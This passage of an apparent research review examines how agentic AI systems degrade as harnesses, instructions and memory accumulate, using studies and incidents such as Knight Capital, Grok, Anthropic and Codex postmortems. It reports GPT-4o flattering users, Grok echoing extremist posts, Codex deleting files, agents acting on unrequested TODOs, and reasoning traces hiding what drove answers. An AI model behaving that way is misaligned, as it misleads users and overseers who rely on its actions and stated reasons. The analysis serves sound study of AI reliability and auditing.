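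Stronger models should leave fewer of these failures, and one of the two models tested, GPT-5.6 Luna, is a weaker member of its family. A team would also catch many of them by keeping the tests from earlier tasks and running them after every change.

The result still conflicts with CodeThread, where the inherited code had passed every existing test and agents nevertheless did worse. In SWE-Maintain, once the researchers had also set aside 28 tasks that were already solved or that they couldn't check, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to +6.1. Several differences between the studies could explain this:

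- Patel's agents rewrote whole functions in the code that the next task concerned. The developers' changes in SWE-Maintain had a median length of 17 lines, and 39% of the later tasks didn't touch any file that an earlier one had changed.
- Code in SWE-Maintain passes earlier tests only where the agent has already done well, which probably favours easier projects.
- Patel and colleagues excluded rewritten code that already solved the next task, and may have lost some of the agents' best work that way.
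- Models may have seen the developers' code during training. This could favour the developers' side in both studies, but more so in CodeThread, which uses well-known benchmarks.

The first difference seems the most important, but nobody has tested it. The studies agree that measures of messy structure failed to predict when inherited code would cause trouble, and that differences in behaviour did better. The changes in input handling that Patel and colleagues found are wrong or unexpected behaviour that no test had yet covered.

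Another SWE-Maintain case shows how such a gap can stay hidden. An agent had to make parse_crontab, a scheduling library, work with Python 3. The developers had fixed the problem for the whole file, but the agent changed only the lines the task used. Its code passed the tests for two tasks in a row. Code the developers added later relied on their file-wide fix, and at the third task 8 of 10 tests failed. The case is slightly unfair to the agent, because anyone writing that later code on top of the agent's version would probably have seen the error at once.

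### The case against messy structure

Three changes in a row are too few to rule out slow structural decay, since it took years for changes to the 5ESS telephone switch to start touching more files. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) measures structure directly. It had agents repeatedly extend their own programs, tracked how much the code's structure eroded and how wordy it became, and found that quality problems accumulate. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Horthy* (2026) reports that Horthy, of HumanLayer, uses these data and a failed experiment at his own company to argue that unattended agents still ruin healthy code.

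Structure also clearly mattered in some anecdotes. The blog post *agentic debt* describes an agent that changed the wrong part of a program because three places contained almost the same interface code, a kind of duplication that can pass every test. The developer merged the copies, deleting about 2,000 lines that were only weeks old, and the agent then built the feature on its first attempt.

*AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) is a registered plan for a much larger comparison, with no results yet. Agents will redo fixes that people made before 2021, and the researchers will use automatic code-analysis tools to compare how quickly signs of technical debt build up over successive releases. If Patel and colleagues are right, such tools miss much of what makes the next agent fail, so even a clear difference would not show how much the difference matters.

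### Longer sequences of work

In *SWE-Milestone*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed agents through longer projects. They divided the histories of seven open-source projects into 98 pieces of work, each changing an average of 27 files. Agents received new requirements as they finished earlier ones, and everything they wrote stayed in the project. For comparison, agents also did each piece separately, starting from the developers' code.

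Scores were over 80% on the separate pieces and at most 38% in continuous work, where Claude Opus 4.6 did best. The score combines new features and damage to old ones:

- recall = new tests passed ÷ new tests required
- precision = (new tests passed + 1) ÷ (new tests passed + old tests broken + 1)
- score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

This scoring method penalizes damage heavily. A typical piece of work has 17 new tests and about 6,200 old ones. If an agent passes all 17 but 1% of the old tests, or 62, now fail, precision is 18 ÷ 80, or 22.5%, and the score is only 37%. So the best agent's 38% doesn't mean most of the software had stopped working. But breaking even 1% of the old tests is a lot of damage in a product people depend on. No agent fully completed more than about 13% of the pieces.

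As the projects went on, agents kept adding features at a fairly steady rate, but they didn't stop old ones from breaking. Early faults spread to later work that depended on the faulty code. Midway through, the agents needed fewer steps than agents doing the same pieces separately (a median of about 0.83 times as many) because they already knew the code. Later they needed more, which Deng and colleagues attribute to repairing accumulated errors. Agents that kept editing the same files without running tests did worst.

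These results fit Pan and colleagues' explanation, but the study doesn't separate poor structure from wrong behaviour. The results may also soon be out of date. In Claude Code, the score rose from 26% with Opus 4.5 to 36% with Opus 4.6, and Anthropic has released several newer models since.

### Copied habits and stale comments

Existing code can also affect an agent's work by serving as an example. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to make small additions to a web program. Each addition had two equally correct solutions, such as returning a task's identifier as a number or as text. With no examples to follow, all four models tested preferred the same solution. When all the existing code used the other one, the agents switched to it in 359 of 360 trials.

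That number is less surprising given that the instructions told the agents to follow the conventions of the existing code. A more informative result is that agents adopted a pattern 96% of the time when three examples of it were in the most closely related files, but only 4% of the time when the three examples were in files for a similar but separate feature. A bad pattern may therefore spread mostly within its own part of a program.

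A written rule can stop agents from copying old code. When all the existing code used the wrong pattern, agents produced working code with the right one in 59 of 60 trials if they had a rule stating that it took priority, but in only 38 of 60 if they just had a code sample. In four open-source projects, a rule in the agent's instruction file raised the number of successes from 0 to 117 out of 120. But a team that adds a rule and leaves the old code in place has to maintain both. If somebody later deletes the rule because it looks unnecessary, agents will probably go back to copying the old code.

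Agents may also treat outdated comments as work to do. Saccone and Garikapati used Google's records of agent sessions to measure how often this happens with TODO comments that refer to bug reports. Agents came across such comments in 13% of the sessions in which they read files, and acted on them 6% of the time. In 83% of the sessions where they acted, the user hadn't asked about the bug. The bug was already closed in about two-fifths of these unrequested cases and still open in most of the others. In one session, an agent changed code for downloading models because of an unrelated TODO, and the user objected.

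Sessions with a detour took 70% more steps, used 77% more tokens and involved about twice as much waiting as comparable sessions. Multiplying the shares together gives a detour in only about 1 session in 150, so these comments raise Google's total token use by roughly half a percent. The estimate covers only one kind of stale text, which the researchers chose because they could check it automatically against the bug records. They also name obsolete specifications as a hazard but give no figures for them. An outdated specification could do more damage, since an agent may build the wrong thing without a visible detour.

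### Agents that revise their own harness

Researchers have also let AI models revise harnesses, which directly tests whether an agentic system can maintain itself. *HarnessX* (2026), by the Darwin Agent Team, builds a harness from separate components that a program can add, replace or remove. After each round of tasks, a maintenance agent condenses the records, then plans, writes and criticises changes. A fixed check then accepts or rejects the changes.

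Over up to 15 rounds, success rates rose in 14 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark, with an average gain of 14.5 percentage points across all 15. The smallest model gained the most, 44 points on a set of simulated household tasks. On GAIA, a varied set of questions for AI assistants, a single harness stopped improving. Keeping several variants for different kinds of task restored progress, with a gain of 13.6 points, but left more harnesses to maintain. The paper's headline results cover success rates but not the size of the revised harnesses.

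*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) measured the size of harnesses that models rewrote for themselves. Each model started with a harness of 49 lines, used it to attempt 60 tasks from five benchmarks, then read the complete records of those attempts and rewrote the harness. After five rounds, GPT-5.6 Sol's harness had 430 lines and scored about 5 points higher on new tasks from the same benchmarks. After two more rounds, on a different kind of task, it had 524 lines. The additions included ways to shorten long outputs, condense the history and independently review finished work.

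The 430-line harness performed about as well as Codex on these benchmarks, though Codex also has to serve human users and keep them safe. A self-written harness can therefore stay small, but Xu had to impose a limit to achieve this. In early trials without one, harnesses filled up with patterns that applied only to individual tasks, and the models were still making large changes in the final rounds. Xu then capped the lines a model could add at 500 in the first round, falling to 100 in the fifth, with deletions not counted. The line counts measure growth, but not how many of the 524 lines the agent still needs.

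Weaker models gained less from revising their own harnesses. GLM-5.3-Flash improved by about 2 points, which could be chance, and GPT-5.6 Luna's harness ended up worse than the 49 lines it started with. *HarnessX* reports the opposite pattern, probably because the weak models there only had to use a harness that a separate agent maintained. Stronger models aren't necessarily tidier, though. In Chakrabarti's experiment, they accumulated more surplus instructions than weaker ones.

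## What kinds of failure should be expected as these systems age?

Parts that a system no longer needs cost money to run and take time to maintain, and they can also contribute to failures. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in technologies that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling, however carefully people run them. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways that designers didn't foresee and operators can't easily see. Tight coupling means that one step follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene before a small fault spreads. In a system with both, several minor failures will sooner or later combine into a major one. Safety devices don't always help, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

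Agentic systems are complex in this sense, since any instruction in a model's context may affect how it follows the others. How tightly coupled they are depends on the job. A coding agent that waits for approval gives its user time to undo a bad edit, but people can read a chatbot's public posts before anyone has time to correct them.

### The reply from reliable organisations

Another group of researchers studied organisations that ought to have had many such accidents but didn't, such as air traffic control and naval aircraft carriers. An early account quoted in *Organizing for Reliability* describes these organisations as doing risky work under time pressure, yet being "nearly error free" in the best cases. The organisations had different lines of authority for normal, busy and emergency periods. On this view, good organisation can prevent accidents that Perrow considered inevitable.

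Safety engineers have criticised both sides. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues object to narrow definitions, unclear concepts and a confusion of reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it does what its designers specified, but a system made of reliable parts can still be dangerous. For example, a harness might correctly load every instruction in a file, including one that somebody should have deleted. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) doubt that findings from high reliability organisations are much use for complex, high-risk systems.

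### Four predictions

Perrow's theory and the evidence on how software ages suggest that four kinds of failure should become more common as an agentic system accumulates parts.

**Changes that are harmless alone will do harm in combination.** If any two parts have a 1 in 1,000 chance of interfering with each other, a system with 40 parts (780 pairs) should contain about 0.8 harmful pairs on average. A system with 80 parts (3,160 pairs) should contain about 3. Good boundaries between parts would lower both averages.

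**Forgotten parts will become active again.** Developers often leave unused parts in place because removing them takes more knowledge than adding them did. Nobody tests these parts while the code around them changes, so they may no longer work safely if a later change switches them back on.

**Quality will fall without an obvious error.** Ordinary programs often crash when something breaks, but a model given poor input usually produces a plausible answer. Small losses are also hard to measure. By the earlier calculation, detecting a fall in success from 90% to 87% takes about 1,800 runs of each version, compared with 200 for a fall to 80%.

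**People will blame the wrong component.** Users see only the final output, so a fault in the harness, the servers or the prompt can make it look as if the model has become less capable.

A bug in a recent change doesn't by itself support any of these predictions, since changes cause faults in new programs too. For each incident, it helps to ask whether the same change would have done as much harm in a small, new system.

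### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

On 1 August 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital made a disastrous series of trades because of code it had stopped using nine years earlier. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, reconstructed the events in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its order router, SMARS, divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues. An old function called Power Peg had once done part of this work. It counted the shares already traded and stopped sending small orders once it had filled the customer's order. The trouble built up in four steps:

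1. In 2003, Knight stopped using Power Peg but left it on the servers, where other code could still start it.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in SMARS and didn't retest Power Peg, which could no longer tell when an order was complete.
3. In 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (an on/off setting) that had once activated it.
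4. In the last days of July, a technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

When trading began, the seven updated servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it couldn't detect that it had already filled them. From 212 customer orders, SMARS made 4 million trades in 45 minutes, covering 397 million shares. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost over $460 million on these positions.

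From about 8:01 that morning, before trading started, Knight's system sent staff 97 automatic e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After trading started, engineers tried removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made things worse, because the same flag now started Power Peg on those servers too.

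The case fits three of the predictions. A forgotten part became active again, several changes did harm only in combination, and engineers removed the wrong code. The failure was far from silent, but senior staff who saw positions piling up couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from.

Haste may have contributed, since the SEC approved the exchange's programme only four weeks before it began. But if Knight had deleted Power Peg in 2003, the missed server would probably just have failed to handle the new orders properly, instead of causing a disaster.

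The case gives less support to Perrow's claim that such accidents are inevitable. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the servers could have prevented it. Knight was also nothing like the organisations that the reliability researchers studied. It had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted trades, but hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop SMARS. Ten months earlier, it had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading system used leftover test data, and had fixed only that problem.

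### Grok and the retired instructions

The AI incident most like Knight's involved Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025, it posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. xAI said an update to other code the night before had unexpectedly reactivated retired instructions, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

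xAI noticed the bad replies the next morning and ran ablations to find the instructions responsible. It named three passages. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". The others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human in an engaging way. When a post was extremist, xAI said, these instructions led Grok to echo it. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. The company then removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt.

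A simpler explanation is that xAI deliberately changed Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, as Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*. The new text told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". If that change was enough to cause the replies, retired instructions need not have played a part.

xAI's account fits the prediction about forgotten parts, and it explains the timing well. But the company had an obvious interest in blaming old code, and its statement gave no results from the ablations. Even if the account is right, the same sentences would presumably have done the same harm in a prompt written that day. What accumulation adds is that the sentences could return without anyone choosing to include them.

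### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that three faults in the systems that run Claude on Anthropic's servers made its answers worse in August and September 2025. These systems sit beneath the harness, but every agent that uses Claude depends on them.

| Fault | Began | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The router sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts | 5 August | Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and finished the rollout by 18 September |
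| A wrong setting made some servers choose very unlikely tokens, such as Thai characters in English answers | 25 August | Engineers reversed it on 2 September and added a test for unexpected characters |
| New code for choosing tokens triggered a hidden compiler bug | 25–26 August | Engineers restored the old code for different models from 4 September, then switched to an exact method |

The routing fault at first affected only 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers greatly increased that share, which peaked at 16% two days later. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages tended to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. The routine change would have been harmless without the existing bug.

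The compiler bug depended more clearly on the system's history. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround because the software occasionally dropped the most likely token. The following August, they rewrote the surrounding code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results.

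Here the harm came from removing an old part, the reverse of what happened at Knight. The workaround had a second effect that nobody knew about, as a strange exception in a billing program might. Teams therefore can't assume that deleting a part is safe, even when they know why somebody added it.

The faults were also hard to notice and trace. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but engineers didn't immediately connect them with the routine change made that day. The compiler bug could appear or disappear depending on unrelated operations, or on whether a debugging tool was running. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. On 12 September, more than two weeks after the bug appeared, Anthropic was still adding a model to the list of those affected in *Model output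 quality* (2025).

Some people blamed the decline on a deliberate choice by Anthropic rather than on faults in its software. Anthropic responded that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load (Willison, 2025, *Anthropic status*).

The wrong server setting would have caused the same trouble on a new system, so it didn't depend on accumulated complexity. The routing fault became serious only through an interaction, but that interaction didn't require an old part. Only the compiler bug clearly depended on something left over from the past.

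### Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic later traced another decline to three changes in Claude Code, including the length limit that its developers found by ablation. In Anthropic's account, the dates are:

| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower default for how much the model reasons before answering | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
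| Limiting the length of the model's text | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

Lowering the default was a deliberate trade-off, so accumulated complexity doesn't explain it. At the higher setting, the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. Internal tests showed slightly worse results but much shorter waits at the lower setting. Anthropic explained the change inside the product and reversed it when users said they preferred better answers.

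The harness was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user resumed a session after an hour's break, to make resuming cheaper. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning again at every later turn. Claude had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it seemed forgetful and repeated itself. The bug also stopped the system from reusing cached text, which Anthropic thinks is why some users reached their usage limits sooner. Those users could easily have mistaken this for a separate problem.

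A programmer could make this mistake in a new program, but the complexity of the system made it harder to find. The bug involved Claude Code's handling of context, Anthropic's interface for sending requests to the model, and the model's reasoning feature. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and the change that introduced it had passed code reviews and automated tests, as harness regressions often do. Staff took over a week to find and confirm the cause. Better models may help find such bugs. When Anthropic later gave Opus 4.7 the necessary code from several repositories, it found the bug, although Opus 4.6 didn't.

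Anthropic says the length limit hurt coding "in combination with other prompt changes", which fits the first prediction. But it published no test of the limit without those other changes, so the limit might have done the same harm in a much shorter prompt.

The three changes reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a general but inconsistent decline. In an independent audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls, Stella Laurenzo found that Claude had begun editing code sooner, with less research beforehand (InfoQ, 2026). These symptoms closely match Anthropic's account, though that account doesn't confirm every claim in the audit. Such records can show that an agent's behaviour has changed without showing which component caused the change. Anthropic found that the underlying model service was unaffected.

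### The fault that OpenAI's search missed

OpenAI ran a similar investigation in October 2025, after complaints about Codex increased around the launch of a new model. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the Codex team found no single large cause but several small ones, including slightly worse performance on older hardware. A separate bug that sometimes made the model switch languages mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Repeatedly summarising a long conversation also made the model less accurate.

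To narrow the search, the team removed over 60 feature flags, which turn optional code on or off, and began removing 80 more. In principle, 60 such flags allow about a billion billion combinations. Most would never occur or make any difference, but engineers can't tell in advance which ones matter. The clean-up is good evidence that accumulated options make faults harder to trace, whatever caused the faults.

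johnzfitch explains in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* that a security precaution released on 1 October removed settings that some programs use to find shared code libraries. Some programs launched by Codex then used slower libraries without reporting an error. In johnzfitch's test, a calculation that should have taken 0.24 seconds took 2.71. OpenAI had tested every release from 0.40 onwards, including the affected ones, but missed the fault because it appeared only on certain users' setups.

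johnzfitch reported the cause in January 2026. OpenAI merged a fix the next day, 100 days after the affected release, and OpenAI confirmed the problem in its release notes. According to OpenAI's note on the fix, developers had added the precaution because it seemed prudent, not because of a known security problem.

This is the clearest case of a silent loss, and it supports Perrow's point that safety measures can cause failures. But it is weak evidence about ageing, because Codex was less than a year old and the same precaution would have slowed the same calculations in a tiny program. People reasonably suspected the new model because it had come out two weeks earlier.

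### When the model's own behaviour is the cause

Some of the problems Tibo reports don't fit the pattern, because they came from the model's behavior and could have occurred in a new harness with no leftover parts. When Codex failed to apply an edit, the model sometimes deleted the whole file and created it again. An interruption between those two steps could leave the user without the file. The model also retried slow tasks with longer and longer time limits. Tibo links this to OpenAI having designed the model to be very persistent.

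OpenAI planned to correct the file deletions mainly by improving future models, and to limit risky sequences of edits in the meantime. These limits can become unnecessary complexity once a better model arrives.

An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, also falls outside the pattern, even though it closely matches the first prediction. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused the problem together. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which probably weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

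Most evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company finished the rollout on 25 April, recognised the problem by 27 April, changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous model the next day. The harmful combination was in the model's training rather than in old code or instructions. Harmless changes can therefore combine badly without years of accumulation, so such a case doesn't by itself show that an agent is ageing.

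### Which failures become public

These incidents are a selected sample and may not be representative. Companies usually publish detailed accounts after many users have complained, so declines that nobody notices are probably underrepresented. The Codex slowdown became public because one affected user had the skill and patience to trace it. Published accounts may also make combined failures look more common than they are, because a strange interaction is more likely to get a long technical article than an ordinary bug fixed the same afternoon.

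The companies also choose what to disclose and how to describe it. Outsiders can check the Codex fault in public code, but they have to take xAI's word about the retired instructions. Only the xAI incident and Anthropic's compiler bug clearly involved parts left from an earlier version, and those parts were much younger than Knight's nine-year-old code. These cases show that all four kinds of failure can happen in AI systems, but they can't show whether the failures become more frequent with age. Measuring that would require companies to publish every change they reversed, including minor ones, and the total number of changes at each stage of a system's life.

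## Can an auditor still establish what the system is and why it acted?

An auditor with access to a company's records should be able to establish more than the outsiders who have to rely on xAI's account of Grok, provided the right records exist. The auditor might be a regulator, a customer's security team or an expert working for a court.

In a hypothetical case, an employer uses an agent to screen job applications, and on 18 March the agent rejects an applicant. By the time she complains in early October, the agent has a newer model, dozens more instructions and almost seven months of extra memory notes. To find out what happened, an auditor has to list the system's components, reconstruct the version that acted, reproduce its behaviour and attribute it to a cause.

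### What growth does to each task

Listing the components takes longer as a system grows, mainly because the parts have different owners. The employer writes the instruction file, outside suppliers provide skills and tools, and the agent writes its own memory. The harness also inserts reminders that users may never see. A hand-written inventory will go out of date, as design documents do, so having the harness produce one at the start of every run is safer. The inventory should list every prompt, tool definition, skill, permission rule and memory file, each with a hash, a short code computed from the item's contents that changes if even one character does.

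The auditor can't tell from a list of the system's parts in October what ran in March. A harness with ten releases a week would have changed about 290 times in between. Even the exact time of the decision may not identify the version. Ge and colleagues describe how Anthropic kept old and new versions of its research agent running side by side during updates, so that agents could finish tasks they had already started. In such a system, two applications that arrive in the same minute could go through different versions.

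Each run therefore needs a version label, and the company has to keep the text that the label refers to. Even if each first request were as long as Claude Code's, at 77,601 characters, complete copies for 520 releases a year would take up only about 40 MB. Memory is easier to lose because the agent overwrites its own notes, so the harness needs to save a copy of them when each session starts. The record should also give the model's exact identifier, though that may not be enough, because during Anthropic's faults of August 2025, different servers handled requests for the same model differently.

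Once the auditor has the right version, they have to run the application many times to reproduce the rejection, because an agent can act differently each time. If the agent makes the questionable decision in 1 run out of 100, the auditor needs about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Every tool added to the system also brings in outside information that may have changed since March. If the auditor has a full trace, including the results of each tool call, they can replay those results, but only until the agent takes a step that it didn't take the first time.

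If the supplier shut the model down over the summer, the employer can't rerun the March version at all, however good its records are. An employer that uses an open-weight model can avoid this by keeping a copy.

As a system grows, the auditor's hardest task becomes working out what caused an action. The auditor can remove a suspect instruction, rerun the agent on the same job application and see whether it rejects the application less often. But duplicate rules can hide each other's effects, and testing every combination of *n* instructions would take 2^n tests. If training has moved a behaviour into the model's weights, the auditor has no instruction to remove. The most useful record is the reason for each change. A note such as "added after two applicants without a driving licence reached the interview" suggests which instruction to test first. It doesn't prove that the instruction caused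 the rejection, so the auditor still needs a version of the system that can be run.

An auditor with good records can therefore establish almost completely what a system is, even a large one. Reproducing and explaining a decision also depend on whether the supplier still offers the model and on how strongly the system's parts interact.

### Owners who lost track of their own systems

An auditor would normally start by asking the owner what the system contains. Tanner Kohler's articles on a 2026 study suggest that some owners couldn't answer. Nielsen Norman Group's *The 3 Roles of Context for AI Agents* reports that the participants used Claude every day for substantial professional work, and that each had built a collection of files, databases and live connections for it to draw on. Many had little technical background. They often worked alone, with guidance from the AI and from posts on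 X or Reddit.

In Nielsen Norman Group's *The New Big Ball of Mud*, published in October 2026, Kohler calls what they built "big balls of mud". The term comes from Foote and Yoder's *Big Ball of Mud* (1997), an essay on why so much working software has hardly any structure. Kohler's team saw five of the patterns that Foote and Yoder had described:

- **Throwaway code:** a quick first version stays in use. One example is a file of rules that a user has the AI write to stop an agent's annoying behaviour, and never tests thoroughly.
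- **Piecemeal growth:** the owner adds parts as needs arise, until they sprawl.
- **Keep it working:** the owner changes a bit at a time, so that the whole system never has to stop.
- **Sweeping it under the rug:** the owner closes off the worst parts behind a tidy front.
- **Reconstruction:** the owner gives up on the system and starts again, keeping only the lessons.

Foote and Yoder blamed such systems largely on shortages of time, money and skill. Kohler thinks abundance now has the same effect, because building takes so few resources that nobody has to choose what to build. One participant said people "start overbuilding because it feels productive".

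Nielsen Norman Group's *Context Libraries* shows the consequences for an audit most clearly. Participants often wrote a file once and used it for months, although much of it no longer matched how they worked. They rarely edited these files and often couldn't find them. Some kept running scheduled routines they had gradually stopped trusting. An auditor who interviewed these people would get an incomplete and perhaps incorrect list of components.

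This was a qualitative study, so it can show how people lose track of a system but not how many do. All the participants used Claude, and most companies have stricter habits than someone building alone. Nielsen Norman Group also has a commercial interest in the finding, because it sells a course on managing context and advertises it in these articles. The observations are still believable because they match the findings of larger studies of instruction files. Kohler concedes that these systems work surprisingly well until they become too complicated to direct or diagnose. Foote and Yoder similarly accepted some mess while people are still learning what a system needs to do, as long as somebody cleans it up afterwards.

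### Readable traces and stated reasons

In one respect an agent is easier to audit than most older software, because its trace can include the original request, every tool call, every result and the model's written reasoning, mostly in plain English. By contrast, staff at Knight Capital couldn't quickly trace their unwanted positions. Outsiders can also use traces, as Stella Laurenzo did to audit Claude Code sessions.

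How far an auditor can trust a trace depends on which component wrote each part of it. The harness records tool calls as it carries them out, so a trace showing that the agent opened the applicant's CV and then used the rejection tool is good evidence that it did. But the model writes the account of its reasons, and that account may leave out what caused the decision.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions to test whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are old now, and a model can answer a quiz question without working much out in writing, so the figures for a current agent on a long task may be quite different. Even so, an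 auditor can't treat an agent's stated reason as proof of why it acted.

The auditor can still test the agent's stated reason as a hypothesis. Suppose the agent wrote that it rejected the applicant because she had no driving licence. The auditor adds a licence to her application and runs it again many times. If the agent still rejects her about as often, the licence wasn't the deciding factor. The auditor can then change things the agent never mentioned, such as her age or a gap in her employment. This is a better check than anyone could make on a human recruiter, who can't judge the same application 300 times without remembering it. But the test again requires the March model.

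Traces may also become less useful. If a harness replaces a long history with a summary, as Codex does, auditors can read the original text only if the harness saved it first. Some suppliers give customers only a summary of the model's reasoning. Reid and colleagues warn that messages between agents could drift into forms people can't read, and that some oversight techniques depend on properties of current models that may not last.

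### How long an evaluation stays current

Companies also evaluate agents before anything goes wrong, and an auditor may want to rely on the results. At ten harness releases a week, each version is current for an average of 168 ÷ 10 = 16.8 hours. By the time a day-long evaluation finishes, the developers will usually have replaced the version it tested.

Counting only stable releases gives a longer life, such as 67 hours at Codex's 2.5 a week. On the other hand, the harness is only one of the parts that change. If parts change independently, their rates add up:

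average life of a configuration in hours = 168 ÷ (total changes per week)

Suppose the employer's harness changes 10 times a week, its instructions twice, its memory 15 times and its model once every 10 weeks. That makes 27.1 changes a week, so an exact configuration lasts about six hours on average.

A new version number doesn't make an old result false, and many releases only fix a menu or add a translation. It seems reasonable to carry a result over to a new version in three situations.

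**The change can't affect the behaviour.** Developers can replay recorded sessions through the new harness and check whether the requests it sends to the model are identical to the old ones. If they are, and neither the model nor the code that runs and restricts its tools has changed, the old result should still hold for those kinds of session.

**Something outside the model guarantees the result.** For example, the finding that Vercel's d0 can't alter the company's data stays true however the prompt changes, as long as d0's access remains read-only.

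A retest needs many runs to show that a changed agent has had no important loss in performance. If the agent's true success rate is 90% in both versions, about 450 runs of each are needed for an 80% chance of ruling out a drop of more than 5 percentage points (one-sided test at the 5% level).

Retests can miss a gradual decline if a team compares each release only with the one before. If the team accepts a loss of up to 2 points each time, the agent could be 20 points worse after ten releases without having failed a comparison. To prevent this, the team should compare every new version with the same fixed baseline, which again requires it to preserve an old version that runs.

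Evidence about rare dangers is harder to carry over from one version to the next. If an agent does nothing unsafe in 300 runs, the evaluators can be 95% confident that it acts unsafely in less than about 1% of similar runs. If they instead give each of ten versions 30 runs and see nothing unsafe, the limit for any one version is about 10%. They can pool the runs to get back to 1%, but only if they assume that all ten versions behave alike, which is what they wanted to find out.

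Periodic evaluations can miss short-lived versions that matter. Anthropic limited the length of Claude's text for four days in April 2026. Evaluations on 15 and 21 April would both have missed that limit, and an auditor would learn little from either about a bad edit that Claude Code made on 18 April. Research on agents has a similar weakness. In the 355 papers that Ge and colleagues reviewed, controlled evaluations are common, but evidence from sustained operation is more limited.

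### Safety cases that have to keep up

Evaluations are often evidence for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers already write them for railways and nuclear plants. A safety case breaks the overall claim into smaller ones and ties each to its evidence, which helps to show what a change has undermined. For the recruitment agent, part of it might look like this:

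| Claim | Evidence | What would make the evidence out of date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent can't send a rejection without a person's approval | A permission rule, and tests of the code that enforces it | A change to that rule, that code or the e-mail tool |
| The applicant's name doesn't affect the decision | Repeated runs in which only the name differs | A change to the model, instructions or memory |
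| Staff notice bad recommendations | A trial with planted errors | New staff, or a different way of presenting recommendations |

Accumulation weakens the second claim more than the first. Developers can see whether an update touched the code that enforces approval, but any new instruction could in principle affect how the model treats names. The more a safety case relies on the model's behaviour, the more of it the team has to recheck after an edit, which is another reason to put firm rules in code.

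*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments for the safety of advanced AI systems into four types. Developers can argue that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent it from causing one, that it is trustworthy even though it could cause harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Changes to a system should affect these arguments differently. An argument from inability can fail when developers add a tool or improve the harness, even if the model stays the same. An argument from control depends on the harness code, while an argument from trustworthiness depends mostly on the model's training.

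*Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposes a semi-automatic way to keep such arguments up to date. Developers attach measurable indicators to the claims, and software flags a claim for review when its indicator crosses a set limit. The paper demonstrates the method on a safety case about a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. This looks like the right approach for systems that change weekly, but a demonstration can't show whether people would maintain the indicators and limits for years. The safety case itself also needs maintenance and can go out of date like any other document.

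### What EU law requires, and from when

The European Union's AI Act will require some of these records. It covers any provider that places an AI system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based (Article 2, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. An ordinary coding agent is usually not high-risk.

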